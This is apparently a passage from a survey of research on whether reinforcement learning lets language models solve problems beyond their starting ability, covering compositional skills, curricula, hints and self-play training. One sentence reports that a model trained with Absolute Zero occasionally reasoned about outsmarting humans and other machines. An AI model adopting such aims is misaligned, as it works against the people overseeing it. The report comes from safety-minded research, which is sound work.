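| 5 | 4 | 0% | 0% |

After reinforcement learning, the model solved problems at levels 4 and 5 within 16 attempts, although it had never trained on either level.

For a single problem, 1,024 failures rule out only success rates above about 0.3%. But the starting model failed in all 32,768 attempts at the 32 hardest problems, so its average success rate on them is below about one in 11,000, with 95% confidence. This is evidence that training can take a model beyond the practical support of its starting model.

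However, this evidence depends on the token limit. With more tokens, the starting model could presumably solve some of these problems one contraction at a time, just as published starting models match trained ones when allowed longer answers. The solutions show that training produced a shorter procedure, which the starting model lacked.

### How the shortcuts developed

Because Abdulsalam and colleagues knew every rule of the language, they could classify every step the model wrote. Early in training, successful solutions consisted mostly of single contractions, which the model got better at. Macro contractions began to spread after about 5,000 training iterations and outnumbered single contractions after about 12,500. Parallel contractions spread later. By the end, most of the macro contractions in the model's solutions had already appeared at earlier checkpoints, so the model was accumulating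 shortcuts and reusing them rather than finding a new one each time.

The easier levels probably made this possible. Suppose each shortcut saves one step and the model finds a correct one once in a hundred tries. It would then solve a problem that needs four shortcuts once in 100 million attempts, but a problem that needs only one once in a hundred. If practice on the easier problem raises the rate of finding a correct shortcut to one in two, the model would solve the harder problem about 6% of the time.

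They also trained a copy of the model by rejection fine-tuning, in which a model imitates only its own successful attempts. This copy improved faster at first but then levelled off, and it wrote many more invalid shortcuts. A solution can earn the reward even if it contains an invalid step, and imitation reinforces every step in that solution.

GRPO learns from the failures too. In a group of G attempts with n successes, each success has an advantage of √((G − n)/n) and each failure has an advantage of −√(n/(G − n)). If a shortcut appears in k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures, its advantages add up to

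√(n(G − n)) · (k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n))

Suppose two of four attempts succeed, and an invalid shortcut appears in one success and both failures. The sum is 2 · (1/2 − 1) = −1, so GRPO makes the shortcut less probable, while imitation makes it more probable. (The formula leaves out the limit on the size of each update and the penalty for moving away from the starting model.)

The shortcuts developed only after suitable pretraining. In the main experiment, the program that wrote the pretraining chains gave contractions four times their normal weight. If a word allowed three expansions and one contraction, all with the same normal weight, the program chose the contraction with probability 4/7 instead of 1/4. This made contractions more common and made them follow one another more often. Models pretrained with low contraction weights never reliably developed shortcuts.

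To find out which of the two changes mattered, Abdulsalam and colleagues pretrained another model on chains with as many contractions as a weight of 2 produces, but with fewer of them in a row. It did about as badly as a model pretrained with a weight of 1. The pretraining data apparently had to include contractions in a row before reinforcement learning could compress them into single steps. The shortcuts came from computation, since no person or other model supplied examples of them.

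### The same test with a pretrained model

Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, a language model about a hundred times larger. The task was to simplify Boolean circuits, which combine true-or-false inputs through logic gates. To keep Qwen from relying on what it already knew about logic, they gave the gates meaningless names. They taught the model what each gate does by fine-tuning it on examples that removed one gate at a time.

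The 128-token limit was too short for removing gates one by one at the four harder levels. After fine-tuning, the model rarely solved such circuits even in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 circuits at each level within 16 attempts. A program confirmed that every step in these solutions was valid.

One of the shortcuts was X ⊕ (Y ⊕ Y) → X, where ⊕ means that exactly one of the two inputs is true. Y ⊕ Y is always false, so it can be removed. The variable names changed from problem to problem, so the model could not have memorised particular strings. It also correctly used a related rule, X ∨ (Y ⊕ Y) → X, where ∨ means "or", in 7 of 9 circuits, though training had never required it. But it never used (X ∧ Y) ∨ X → X, where ∧ means "and", in any of the 11 circuits where that rule would have helped. The operations it had learned extended only to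 closely related rules, and this one needs a different idea because nothing in the expression is always true or always false.

### Learning to combine functions

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption that joining steps takes no extra skill. They wrote 25 functions that each transform a string of characters, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. One function removes repeated characters, and another puts a pair of marks around every character.

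The researchers first taught all 25 functions, one at a time, to a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters. The model wrote practice solutions with the definitions in view, and the researchers deleted the definitions before training it on the correct solutions, so that it had to recall what each function does from its name alone. During reinforcement learning, the model practised with some of the functions, and the researchers tested it on the others.

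Practice on single functions raised accuracy on them to about 90%, but accuracy stayed below 25% on pairs and near zero on triples. If combining functions took no extra skill, the model would have been right on 81% of pairs and 73% of triples. Practice on pairs raised accuracy on triples from about 5% to 30%, and on chains of four from 1% to 15%. Once the model had learned to combine functions, 55% of its remaining failures were mistakes in a single function.

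Rejection fine-tuning on the same pairs hardly improved accuracy on triples. The skill gained from reinforcement learning even carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A model that had learned only the basic operations of Countdown solved 35% of the harder Countdown problems after reinforcement learning on combinations of string functions.

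Abdulsalam and colleagues object that Llama had probably seen many nested functions in code, so combining functions may not have been entirely new to it. This is one of the reasons they pretrained their own model.

Other experiments suggest that reinforcement learning cannot teach a model to combine skills if its earlier training included no examples of combining them. *Select and Improve* (2026) used chains of arithmetic problems in finite fields, number systems with a limited number of elements. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems helped only when the earlier fine-tuning had included some chains of two. Otherwise, the model did not improve at all, even though it could solve each problem on its own.

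In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), a model that went straight to reinforcement learning on chains of four string functions stayed below 3%. A model that first trained on worked combinations started at about 40%, and reinforcement learning then took it to about 50%. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on the worked combinations.

These results are consistent if the outcome depends on whether the model ever produces a first correct solution. Yuan and colleagues began with pairs, which their model sometimes solved. The other two experiments began with longer chains, so correct solutions were presumably too rare to learn from.

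Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, separately measures how often a starting model produces a complete solution and how reliably it carries out each step in isolation. In tests on three small language models, some models that had mastered every step still failed to improve because they never produced a complete solution during training. Adding a modest number of examples that combined steps, before that training began, led to large gains.

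The benefit of reinforcement learning also depends on whether the starting model has mastered the individual steps. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning with up to 512 attempts per problem. When the starting model had mastered the individual skills, the trained model's lead over it kept growing with the number of attempts. When the starting model had memorised combined solutions without mastering those skills, it caught up with the trained model within 32 attempts.

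### Sudden success after long failure

Sun, Cao and colleagues (*RL Grokking Recipe*, 2025) started with a model that had no successes to learn from. They built DELTA, a set of artificial programming tasks, some based on the 2010 browser game Manufactoria. In the game, the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry, and each part of the factory can take a colour off the front of the tape or add one to the end. They invented new puzzles and a new programming language for the solutions, so no model could have seen either in pretraining.

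In the main group of puzzles, the factory may accept only robots whose tape contains a certain sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters solved none of 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each. Ordinary reinforcement learning on 742 other puzzles got nowhere, because no program passed all the tests. They then trained the model in two stages:

1. **Partial credit.** The reward was the share of test cases that a program got right, so a factory that sorted a few more tapes correctly earned a little more. The gains stopped after about 100 training steps, when hardly any program passed all the tests.
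2. **All or nothing.** The reward went back to 1 for a program that passed every test and 0 for any other. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of the programs passed. Then the success rate shot up, and the final model solved all the test puzzles.

The model wrote 768 programs in each step. Even if only one in 10,000 had been fully correct, the model would have had a correct program to learn from about every 13 steps. Each success makes similar programs more probable, which leads to more successes, so progress can start slowly and then speed up.

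The starting model's score of 0% may slightly understate its ability. If it had a 1 in 10,000 chance of solving a puzzle on each attempt, it would still have had a 28% chance of failing all 12,800 attempts. The logic of the puzzles also resembles that of finite-state machines, a standard topic in computer science, so the model may have known the general idea and lacked only practice with the unfamiliar language. Still, its success rate rose from near zero to near 100% without it seeing any outside solutions.

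Sun and colleagues tried to shorten the long wait before the breakthrough. Showing the model its own earlier successes again made the breakthrough come sooner, but the model then improved more slowly. Telling the model during an attempt which tests had failed also sped up the breakthrough, but made training less stable. On a harder group of puzzles, even with partial credit, the model got only slightly better at passing individual tests and never wrote a fully correct program.

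### Where a first success can come from

With partial credit, computation produces the new content. People have to write a checker that can grade an incomplete solution, but they don't have to supply any solutions. This works well for programs, which can pass some tests and fail others. An attempt at a mathematics problem whose answer is a single number can get partial credit only if another program or model grades the reasoning.

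Easier problems can have the same effect, as in the grammar study, where levels 1 to 3 prepared the model for levels 4 and 5. Computation produces the solutions, but the choice of problems also matters, whether people choose them or, as in some projects, the model invents them itself.

Sun and colleagues tested two sets of intermediate puzzles, about equally difficult, as preparation for the same Manufactoria puzzles. The model mastered the target puzzles almost completely after practising on puzzles about patterns of colours, but made little progress after practising on puzzles that treat the colours as digits of a number. The target puzzles and the colour-pattern puzzles both require finding a pattern in the tape, so their solutions share steps.

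Hints can also make a rare solution more common. For example, the model might solve a problem with a certain technique once in 10,000 attempts, but once in 50 when a hint names the technique.

In *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) had a small OpenAI model write two such hints for each mathematics problem. A hint could be as short as "Pythagorean theorem", and the model that wrote it did not need to solve the problem. They also trained the main model to be more likely to write the successful solutions without a hint.

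Trained with 8 attempts per problem, their model scored 48.9% on five mathematics tests, about the same as the 48.7% that plain GRPO reached with 32. These scores are for a single attempt at each test problem, so they show that the model learned with less computing power, but not that it solved problems the starting model could not. The hints come from outside, though they contain very little information, since picking one technique out of a thousand takes about ten bits.

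*Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2026) gave the model more help, in the form of worked examples. At the start of training, it put two solved examples before a problem half the time, then gradually reduced this to zero. For artificial puzzles, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote the reasoning in the examples. On one such puzzle, sorting words alphabetically, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters reached 76%, compared with 53% after plain GRPO.

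They also tried this with Q, a programming language used mainly in finance. Plain GRPO raised the share of problems a 7-billion-parameter model solved from 0% to 5.0%, and GRPO with examples raised it to 26.3%. The examples were 50 tested programs. Before training, showing the model examples raised its score only to 0.4%, so the examples helped mainly by making the reinforcement learning more effective. With a different reinforcement learning algorithm, however, they lowered the score on a matrix puzzle from 8.7% to 1.7%.

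The most direct way is to train the model on a stronger model's solutions. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, did this for only a few carefully chosen problems. Each of three rounds went as follows:

1. The model makes 256 attempts at every training problem, which shows how many it needs for a first success. The researchers repeat this with three different random seeds and average the results.
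2. A teacher model writes solutions to 20 problems near the limit of the model's ability. Ten are problems that the model solves only after more than 32 attempts, and the other ten are problems that it does not solve within 256.
3. The model trains on these solutions and then practises with GRPO. The researchers choose a range of problems that are hard for the model but still include enough that it can sometimes solve.

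Averaged over five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three mathematics tests, pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points, whereas plain reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Because the teacher's solutions come from outside the model, this gain is not evidence of what a model can reach by itself, but it shows that a small amount of outside help may be enough to extend that reach. Full distillation, which Yue and colleagues found to extend a model's reach, normally uses far more solutions.

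### From artificial tasks to real ones

In the artificial tasks, the required steps are few and easy to identify. The string problems even specify which functions to apply and in what order. In an ordinary mathematics problem, choosing the steps is much of the difficulty.

*OMEGA* (2025) tested this with families of mathematics problems. After reinforcement learning on two skills separately, models often scored above 69% on each but mostly failed at problems that needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise found that training on single skills did not reliably carry over to combined tasks, while training on combined tasks improved performance on both the combined tasks and the single skills.

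Larger models do benefit from such training. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of mathematics problems so that the second needs the answer to the first, and trained models with 4 to 30 billion parameters on them. On chains of three problems, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 69%, compared with 40% after training on separate problems, and the 30-billion-parameter model scored 78%, compared with 58%. But models trained on separate problems could already solve many of these chains, so the gain was in reliability and is little evidence that the training extended the models' reach.

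In some areas, separate skills combine more easily. Sun and colleagues trained a model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls, each with one complication, such as gravity or a moving box. On some combinations of complications that the model had never practised, its success rate rose from near zero to between 60% and 70%. They think this worked because a programmer can add one piece of a simulation to another without a new idea. When a problem needed a new idea, such as a special starting position that makes the motion repeat perfectly, the trained model still failed almost every time.

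Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found limits within a single type of task. After reinforcement learning on Countdown, their model could solve problems with more numbers than it had trained on and build expressions with a structure it had never seen in training. But it first learned expressions whose operations are split evenly between the two sides, and it remained unreliable on those with most of their operations on the right, such as a − (b × (c + d)).

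Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, studied a more practical task, in which a model looks up information to answer questions. Their model, a Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, could search a set of ten paragraphs for each question. Some questions require two searches in sequence. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, the model must first find out who the director is. More attempts cannot make up for a missing second search, so Zhai and colleagues measured pass@(k,T), the chance of at least one correct answer in k attempts with up to T rounds of searching each.

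They trained one copy of the model with GRPO and had another imitate expert searches, both on the same 200 questions. On 100 new questions that needed two searches in sequence, with 64 attempts and five rounds of searching, the results were:

| Model | Solved | Gained | Lost | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 77 | – | – | – |
| Reinforcement learning | 81 | 5 | 1 | +4 |
| Imitation | 73 | 3 | 7 | −4 |

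The difference between the two kinds of training is fairly convincing. The reinforcement learning model solved nine questions that the imitating model could not, while the reverse happened only once. If both models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about 2% of the time. The reinforcement learning model's gain over the starting model is much less certain, since a split at least as uneven as the 5 to 1 observed would happen by chance about 22% of the time. It was also slightly worse than the starting model on the first attempt, at 33.5% compared with 36.3%.

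Zhai and colleagues explain the gain as reweighting. The trained model used much the same searches as before but was better at working out the answer from the results. Imitation reduced the average number of different search sequences per question from 40 to 15, which may be why the model lost questions. The starting model had only 64 attempts at each question, and could easily have solved the five gained questions with more.

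Ordinary reinforcement learning may also remove some of the steps a model could have used to build new procedures. In *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained models with 14 and 32 billion parameters on mathematics problems. GRPO gradually suppressed rare uses of words such as "wait" and "perhaps", which often begin a different line of reasoning. Protecting these words, but not rare words in general, let training continue for 3,000 steps without the collapse seen with other methods. It also raised the 14-billion-parameter model's average score to 2.66 points above that of the best earlier method. Researchers can make sure the useful steps in an artificial task are common enough to survive training, but they often don't know which steps are useful on real problems.

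## Models that set their own problems

In most of the reinforcement learning experiments so far, people or hand-written programs supplied the problems. Some researchers now have the model write the problems as well as solve them. AlphaZero does something similar, since each game it plays against itself creates new positions and the rules determine who won. A language model that invents a question has no such rules, so researchers need another way to check whether the question makes sense and to determine its answer.

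### Problems that a Python interpreter can answer

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, solved this by having the model write computer programs. One language model plays two roles, a proposer that writes tasks and a solver that attempts them. Each task is about a program, its inputs and the outputs it returns:

- **Deduction.** The solver sees a program and an input and predicts the output.
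- **Abduction.** The solver sees a program and an output and looks for an input that produces it.
- **Induction.** The solver sees a few inputs with their outputs and a short description, and writes a program that must also work on examples it has not seen.

A round of training has four steps:

1. The proposer gets a few earlier tasks and an instruction to write something different. It usually writes a new program with an input. For induction, it gets an existing program and writes more inputs and a description.
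2. Python runs the program. The task fails if the program crashes, returns nothing, uses certain risky software packages, or gives different outputs in two runs. Otherwise, the output that Python computed becomes the correct answer, so the model doesn't need to know it.
3. The solver attempts the tasks, and Python checks its answers.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the model in both roles.

The only example that Zhao and colleagues supplied was a program that returns its input unchanged.

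One program the model wrote takes a list of numbers and a target. It computes the list's running totals, looks for two that differ by the target, and returns the earlier one. The solver had to find an input for which the program returns 1. In its written reasoning, it first tried the list 1, 2 with a target of 1, but the running totals are 1 and 3, which differ by 2. Several attempts later it tried 2, −1, 1, again with a target of 1. The running totals are 2, 1 and 2, and the last two differ by 1, so the program returns 1. The proposer had used a different input, but any input that produces the right output counts.

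The proposer's reward depends on how often the current solver succeeds. If s is the share of successful attempts at a task, then

proposer's reward = 1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, and 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1

The solver's reward is 1 for a right answer, −0.5 for a wrong one and −1 for an answer in the wrong format. Zhao and colleagues say the proposer's reward favours moderate difficulty, but the formula gives the highest reward for tasks that the solver rarely solves. With eight attempts, the proposer gets 0.875 for a task solved once and 0.5 for a task solved four times.

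They tested the trained models on three sets of programming problems and six sets of mathematics problems, all written by people:

| Model with 7 billion parameters | Programming | Mathematics | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 before training | 52.0% | 27.5% | 39.8% |
| Qwen2.5 after Absolute Zero | 55.2% | 38.4% | 46.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder before training | 56.6% | 23.9% | 40.2% |
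| Qwen2.5-Coder after Absolute Zero | 61.6% | 39.1% | 50.4% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero, Qwen2.5 trained on 57,000 collected mathematics problems | 55.6% | 41.6% | 48.6% |

Larger coding models gained more. The average score rose by 5.7 points for a 3-billion-parameter model and by 13.2 points for a 14-billion-parameter one. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model gained only 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 from training on existing mathematics problems. It also occasionally wrote in its reasoning about outsmarting humans and other machines, which Zhao and colleagues take as a sign that such training still needs supervision.

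Practice on small programs improved the models' mathematics surprisingly much, perhaps simply because the starting models performed below their ability. Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5 averages 46.7%, almost exactly what Absolute Zero achieved from the same starting model. All these scores are for a single attempt, so we can't tell from them whether the model learned to solve anything it couldn't solve before, even with many attempts.

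The reward for difficulty contributed little. When Zhao and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 only as a solver, its average score fell from 46.8% to 45.4%. When they instead stopped showing the proposer earlier tasks, the score fell to 43.8%. Varied tasks therefore seem to matter more than tasks of exactly the right difficulty.

Any program that can determine the answer can serve as the interpreter. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) uses software that solves optimisation problems, where the aim is to find the best value that satisfies a set of constraints. The trained model averaged 81.6% on six tests, compared with 69.1% for a version not trained in the solver role. With only a right-or-wrong reward for the solver role, the score fell to 68.0%, so the gain seems to have depended on a more detailed reward.

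### Replacing the interpreter with a vote

Python can't compute the answer to a mathematics problem written in ordinary language. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, therefore let the model vote. They start with two copies of the same model and train them in turn, a Challenger that writes questions and a Solver that answers each one ten times. The Solver's most common answer counts as correct. If p is the share of answers that agree with it, the Challenger's reward is

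max(0, 1 − 2·|p − ½| − C/B)

where C is the number of similar questions in a batch of B questions, including the question itself. The last term discourages repetition. The rest is highest when half the answers agree, because the spread of the Solver's rewards, p(1 − p), is then at its largest and training has the most to work with.

| Share of attempts that succeed (Absolute Zero) or agree (R-Zero) | Reward in Absolute Zero | Reward in R-Zero, ignoring repetition |
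|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 30% | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

In each round the Challenger writes 8,000 questions, and the Solver trains on those where between three and seven of its ten answers agreed.

Over three rounds, this raised the average score of a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters from 42.6% to 49.9% on seven mathematics tests. Absolute Zero brought the same model to 46.4%, and training on mathematics problems with human-made answers brought it to 50.6%. So a model can improve markedly in mathematics without an outside source of correct answers, at least for a while.

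In the fourth round the score fell. Huang and colleagues had Google's Gemini model work out the true answers to a sample of the questions, and compared the usual pair of models with a single model that played both roles:

| Round | Score, two models | Correct labels, two models | Score, one model | Correct labels, one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.1% | 71.0% | 47.3% | 63.4% |
| 2 | 48.4% | 56.2% | 47.0% | 46.6% |
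| 3 | 49.1% | 48.8% | 45.6% | 32.6% |
| 4 | 46.5% | 42.2% | 43.9% | 33.8% |

By the third round, half of the Solver's training labels were wrong, yet its score was still rising. A much smaller model, with 0.6 billion parameters, got worse after the first round even though 71% of its labels had been correct. Wrong labels therefore probably don't fully explain the decline. Huang and colleagues suspect that the questions and answers also lose variety, as in model collapse.

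In Absolute Zero, a single model can both set and solve problems because Python computes the answers. In R-Zero, a single model doing both did worse from the start, and Huang and colleagues suspect that it is overconfident about questions it wrote itself.

Other methods replace the vote with a score from the model. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) includes Language Self-Play (Kuba and others, 2025) in this group because its reinforcement learning uses rewards from a model instead of an outside check. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge to the Challenger and the Solver. Scoring doesn't require answers that a program can compare, so in principle it also works for essays, if the model's judgement is good enough.

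### How a shared error becomes a training target

Suppose the correct answer to a question is 12. The Solver answers 15 in half of its attempts because of a recurring mistake, 12 in 30% of them, and various other answers in the rest. If five of ten answers are 15, GRPO gives each of those five an advantage of +1 and every other answer, including the correct ones, an advantage of −1. As a result, the next version of the model makes the mistake more often.

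Using more computing power to collect more votes makes the wrong answer more likely to win. The correct answer, 12, beats 15 about 18% of the time with 10 answers, but only about 1% of the time with 100. Voting works well when the mistakes are scattered. If the model answered 12 in 40% of its attempts and no other number came up often, a large vote would almost always pick 12, and training on the winning answer would be as good as training on the true one.

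R-Zero's reward adds to the problem by pushing the Challenger toward questions on which the Solver's answers are divided, where the majority answer is also least reliable. The question about 12 and 15 earns the full reward because exactly half the answers agree. An ambiguous question earns it too if half the answers are based on the same reading. In Absolute Zero, the reward can push toward hard tasks without making the answers less accurate.

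Under the reweighting formula for reinforcement learning, one round of training with a reward for agreeing with the majority multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^β. With β = 1, an answer that starts at 50% rises to 73%, 88% and then 95% over three rounds, whether or not it is right. A reward for confidence has a similar effect. If the reward for an answer is the logarithm of its probability q under the starting model, the best new policy is proportional to q^(1+β). With β = 1, answers with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% move to 66%, 24% and 11%.

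Researchers call this sharpening. The account comes from a 2025 paper by a different group, also led by a Huang. According to the summary in *Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a model that acts as its own checker concentrates its probability on outputs that were already likely. This improves its first attempt but adds nothing new. Sharpening is still useful for a model that can produce the right answer but does so only 40% of the time.

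*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) shows that a family of such rewards, including majority votes and several measures of confidence, leads to sharpening. In the experiments, performance first rose and then fell with every method. The timing of the fall depended much more on how well the starting model's confidence matched its accuracy than on the training settings. Training on small sets of problems, however, avoided the collapse even when the model's initial preferences were all wrong. Rewards based on a check that is easier than solving the problem also led to steady improvement, although He and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

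### Measuring what self-training adds

Qi and colleagues measured how much a model loses by judging its own answers. They used Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which some people always tell the truth, the others always lie, and the solver has to work out from their statements who is who. A Gemma 3 model with 4 billion parameters wrote several solutions to each puzzle and then judged them repeatedly, and training made the accepted solutions more probable than the rejected ones. For comparison, they also sorted the solutions by the true answers. The model trained on puzzles with two or three people and faced up to eight in the tests:

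| Training | All test puzzles | Puzzles with 6 to 8 people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0% | 10.3% |
| One round with its own judgements | 40.7% | 17.5% |
| Three rounds with its own judgements | 44.1% | 19.7% |
| One round with true answers | 46.6% | 21.4% |
| One round with its own judgements, then one with true answers | 53.2% | 30.2% |

A single round with true answers improved the model more than three rounds without them. When the second round also used the model's own judgements, accuracy reached at most 43.3%, about ten points lower than with true answers.

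The size of this gap depends on how well the model can judge. A 1-billion-parameter model improved only from 7.8% to 8.4%. A 12-billion-parameter model reached 52.8% by criticising and revising its own solutions, nearly matching the 53.6% it reached with true answers, though this took much more computing power.

A perfect checker prevents wrong labels, but the model may still stop improving. Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, tested this with a small programming language for transforming text such as names and dates. Writing and running a random program in this language is easy, but working out the program from its results is hard. The model, a Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, saw two examples of what a program does and tried to write one that also worked on further examples. After each round, a new version of the model trained on the previous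 version's successful programs.

Averaged over four training runs, the share of easier tasks solved within eight attempts rose by 7.2 points in the first round and 1.9 in the second. On harder tasks, the gains were 5.1 and 2.8 points. For one of the runs, Strozzi also reports the scores before and after both rounds in detail:

| Model and number of attempts | Easier tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
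| Starting model, 8 attempts | 46.0% | 38.0% |
| Trained model, 8 attempts | 53.0% | 46.0% |
| Starting model, 64 attempts | 68.0% | 57.5% |
| Trained model, 64 attempts | 61.5% | 52.5% |

The starting model overtook the trained one at 64 attempts in all four runs. This is the same crossing that Yue and colleagues found for RLVR, with an exact checker and no outside solutions at any stage. But the model trained for only two rounds, and only by imitating its own successes. In the experiment with the invented language of 20 letters, that kind of training also levelled off early, while GRPO kept improving.

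The August audit by Xu and colleagues suggests that some reported gains are not real. They gave a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters 128 attempts at each of 60 AIME problems, then repeated the test later without any further training. The model failed every attempt at 25 problems in the first test, but solved 7 of those in the second. A standard measure would count this as extending the model's reach to 28% of its unsolved problems.

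Chance easily produces this result. A model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts on average will fail every attempt in one set of 128 and succeed at least once in the next about a quarter of the time. Requiring two successes did not remove the error. Over 110 comparisons of the untrained model with itself, 5.8% of unsolved problems still counted as gained. Xu and colleagues therefore combined eleven tests of the untrained model, for a total of 1,408 attempts per problem, and checked statistically whether each trained model did better on each problem. They found no gains when they applied this method to the untrained model.

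They then trained copies of the model for three rounds on solutions to the same stream of problems, changing only where the solutions came from and how they were selected. One version selected solutions by the model's own majority vote, and another by the true answers. In a third, a much larger OpenAI model wrote the solutions. A fourth used the majority vote as a reward for reinforcement learning.

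- **Accuracy.** Solutions from the larger model raised the AIME score by 13 to 16 points. Three runs with the majority vote changed it by +3.3, −1.5 and +0.7 points, and selection by true answers added 1.8.
- **Rarely solved problems.** The untrained model solved 22 of the problems at most five times in 1,408 attempts. The larger model's solutions led to a clear improvement on 8 to 11 of these, depending on the run, while the versions trained on their own solutions improved on none, one or two.
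- **Losses.** On a separate set of 1,163 problems near the limit of the model's ability, 88 problems that it had usually solved became mostly unsolved after training with the majority vote, and 106 after selection by true answers. For the untrained model, the typical number was 8.

Distillation taught the model to solve some of the rarely solved problems, so self-training failed to teach it some problems that it was able to learn. On the ten problems that the untrained model never solved, the difference between the methods could be due to chance. The training was also short, at about 270 steps, and changed only a small set of added parameters.

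With the vote as a reward, the model ended up repeating itself endlessly in all three runs on AIME. In one of them, the share of correct votes rose from 78% to 85% just before the end, so a developer who watched only the votes would have thought training was going well. Meanwhile, the share of test answers cut off at the token limit rose from 47% to 96%.

In all these tests, though, the problems came from a fixed collection or a random generator. The results are strong evidence that a model adds little to what it can reach by judging or imitating its own answers. They are weaker evidence about Absolute Zero, where the problems change as the model improves.

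### Tasks with something left to learn

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* that new problems are not enough, because self-play can improve a language model only while the synthetic data it produces contains structure the model can learn, in the sense of epiplexity. A proposer could write millions of programs that each multiply two different numbers. Every task would be new and Python would confirm every answer, but a solver that can already multiply would learn nothing. A program that scrambles its input with a cryptographic code makes an equally valid abduction task, but the solver would have no realistic chance of solving it.

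This is a reason to aim for medium difficulty, but a success rate only roughly indicates how much a model can learn from a task. A model may get half its answers right because it is learning a method, or because it is guessing between two options. Liu and colleagues estimated the learnable information in self-generated deduction, abduction and induction tasks and found that the amount varied a lot from round to round.

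The position paper names three conditions for continued progress. First, some part of the work has to be easier than another, as checking is often easier than solving, and a better solver should help to produce better tasks and checks. Second, the model's capacity has to grow, through more parameters or more computing time per answer, because every task eventually becomes either familiar or too hard for a model of fixed capacity. Third, the loop needs information from outside. The paper's estimates show that learnable information is unstable, but they don't show that meeting the three conditions would keep a loop going.

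A model can produce harder tasks with reliable answers by building a small simulated world and generating questions about it. *CauSim* (Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar, 2026) does this for cause and effect. Its simulators are Python programs in which each variable has a rule for computing its value from its causes and some hidden factors. For example, a drug may activate a blocker that shrinks a tumour, and the question might be how large a patient's tumour would have been with the drug, given its size without it. No hospital can observe this, but the program can compute it by trying possible values of the hidden factors, keeping those that fit the observation, and running again with the drug switched on. Any outcome found this way counts as correct.

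When a model sets its own problems, the checks apply to the task as well as the answer. The model builds a simulator one variable at a time, and each addition has to pass checks before the next. Astorga and colleagues tested this method by having a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters turn a medical scale for stroke severity into a simulator. The simulator passed all checks and matched a reference version in 52 of 100 attempts, compared with 20 of 100 when the model wrote the whole program at once. Models can also rewrite a simulator in ordinary language. To test the description, a model translates it back into code, which has to behave like the original simulator.

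The same Qwen model then built 180 simulators with meaningless variable names and trained on its own correct answers to questions about them. It improved about as much as it did with simulators built by the much stronger GPT-5. The builder's ability mattered little, which suggests most of the benefit came from running the programs. However, the experiment covered only one cycle of self-improvement, and the simulators had at most ten main variables.

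The checks can't verify that a simulator's rules are true. This doesn't matter when the variables are meaningless, but a simulator with a wrong rule about a real drug could pass every check and teach the model something false. In the main experiments, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on meaningless variables improved from 14.7% to 39.2% on new simulators of the same kind, close to GPT-5.5's 44.7%. On simulators with medical variables, it improved from 18.3% to 31.1%, while GPT-5.5 scored 60.9%.

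### Where the variety comes from

Models that write their own tasks tend to repeat themselves, so all these methods need a source of variety. The training procedure provides some of it. R-Zero's 4-billion-parameter model scored 49.1% with a penalty for repetition and 45.8% without it. Absolute Zero's score fell by about as much when the proposer was not shown earlier tasks.

The subjects of these problems come from human text. Absolute Zero's proposer wrote programs that compute the area of a triangle with Heron's formula, which it could do because the formula was in its pretraining data. R-Zero prompts its Challenger to write competition problems and lists fields of mathematics, from algebra to statistics. "Zero data" in the names and titles of these methods means no additional data, and the training loops recombine knowledge that people wrote down.

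Python adds the results of running programs, which are computation, not new facts about the world. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) uses a little human help and builds on R-Zero's code. In its training runs, the solver's accuracy dropped sharply each time a new batch of questions arrived, showing that the challenger kept finding harder ones.

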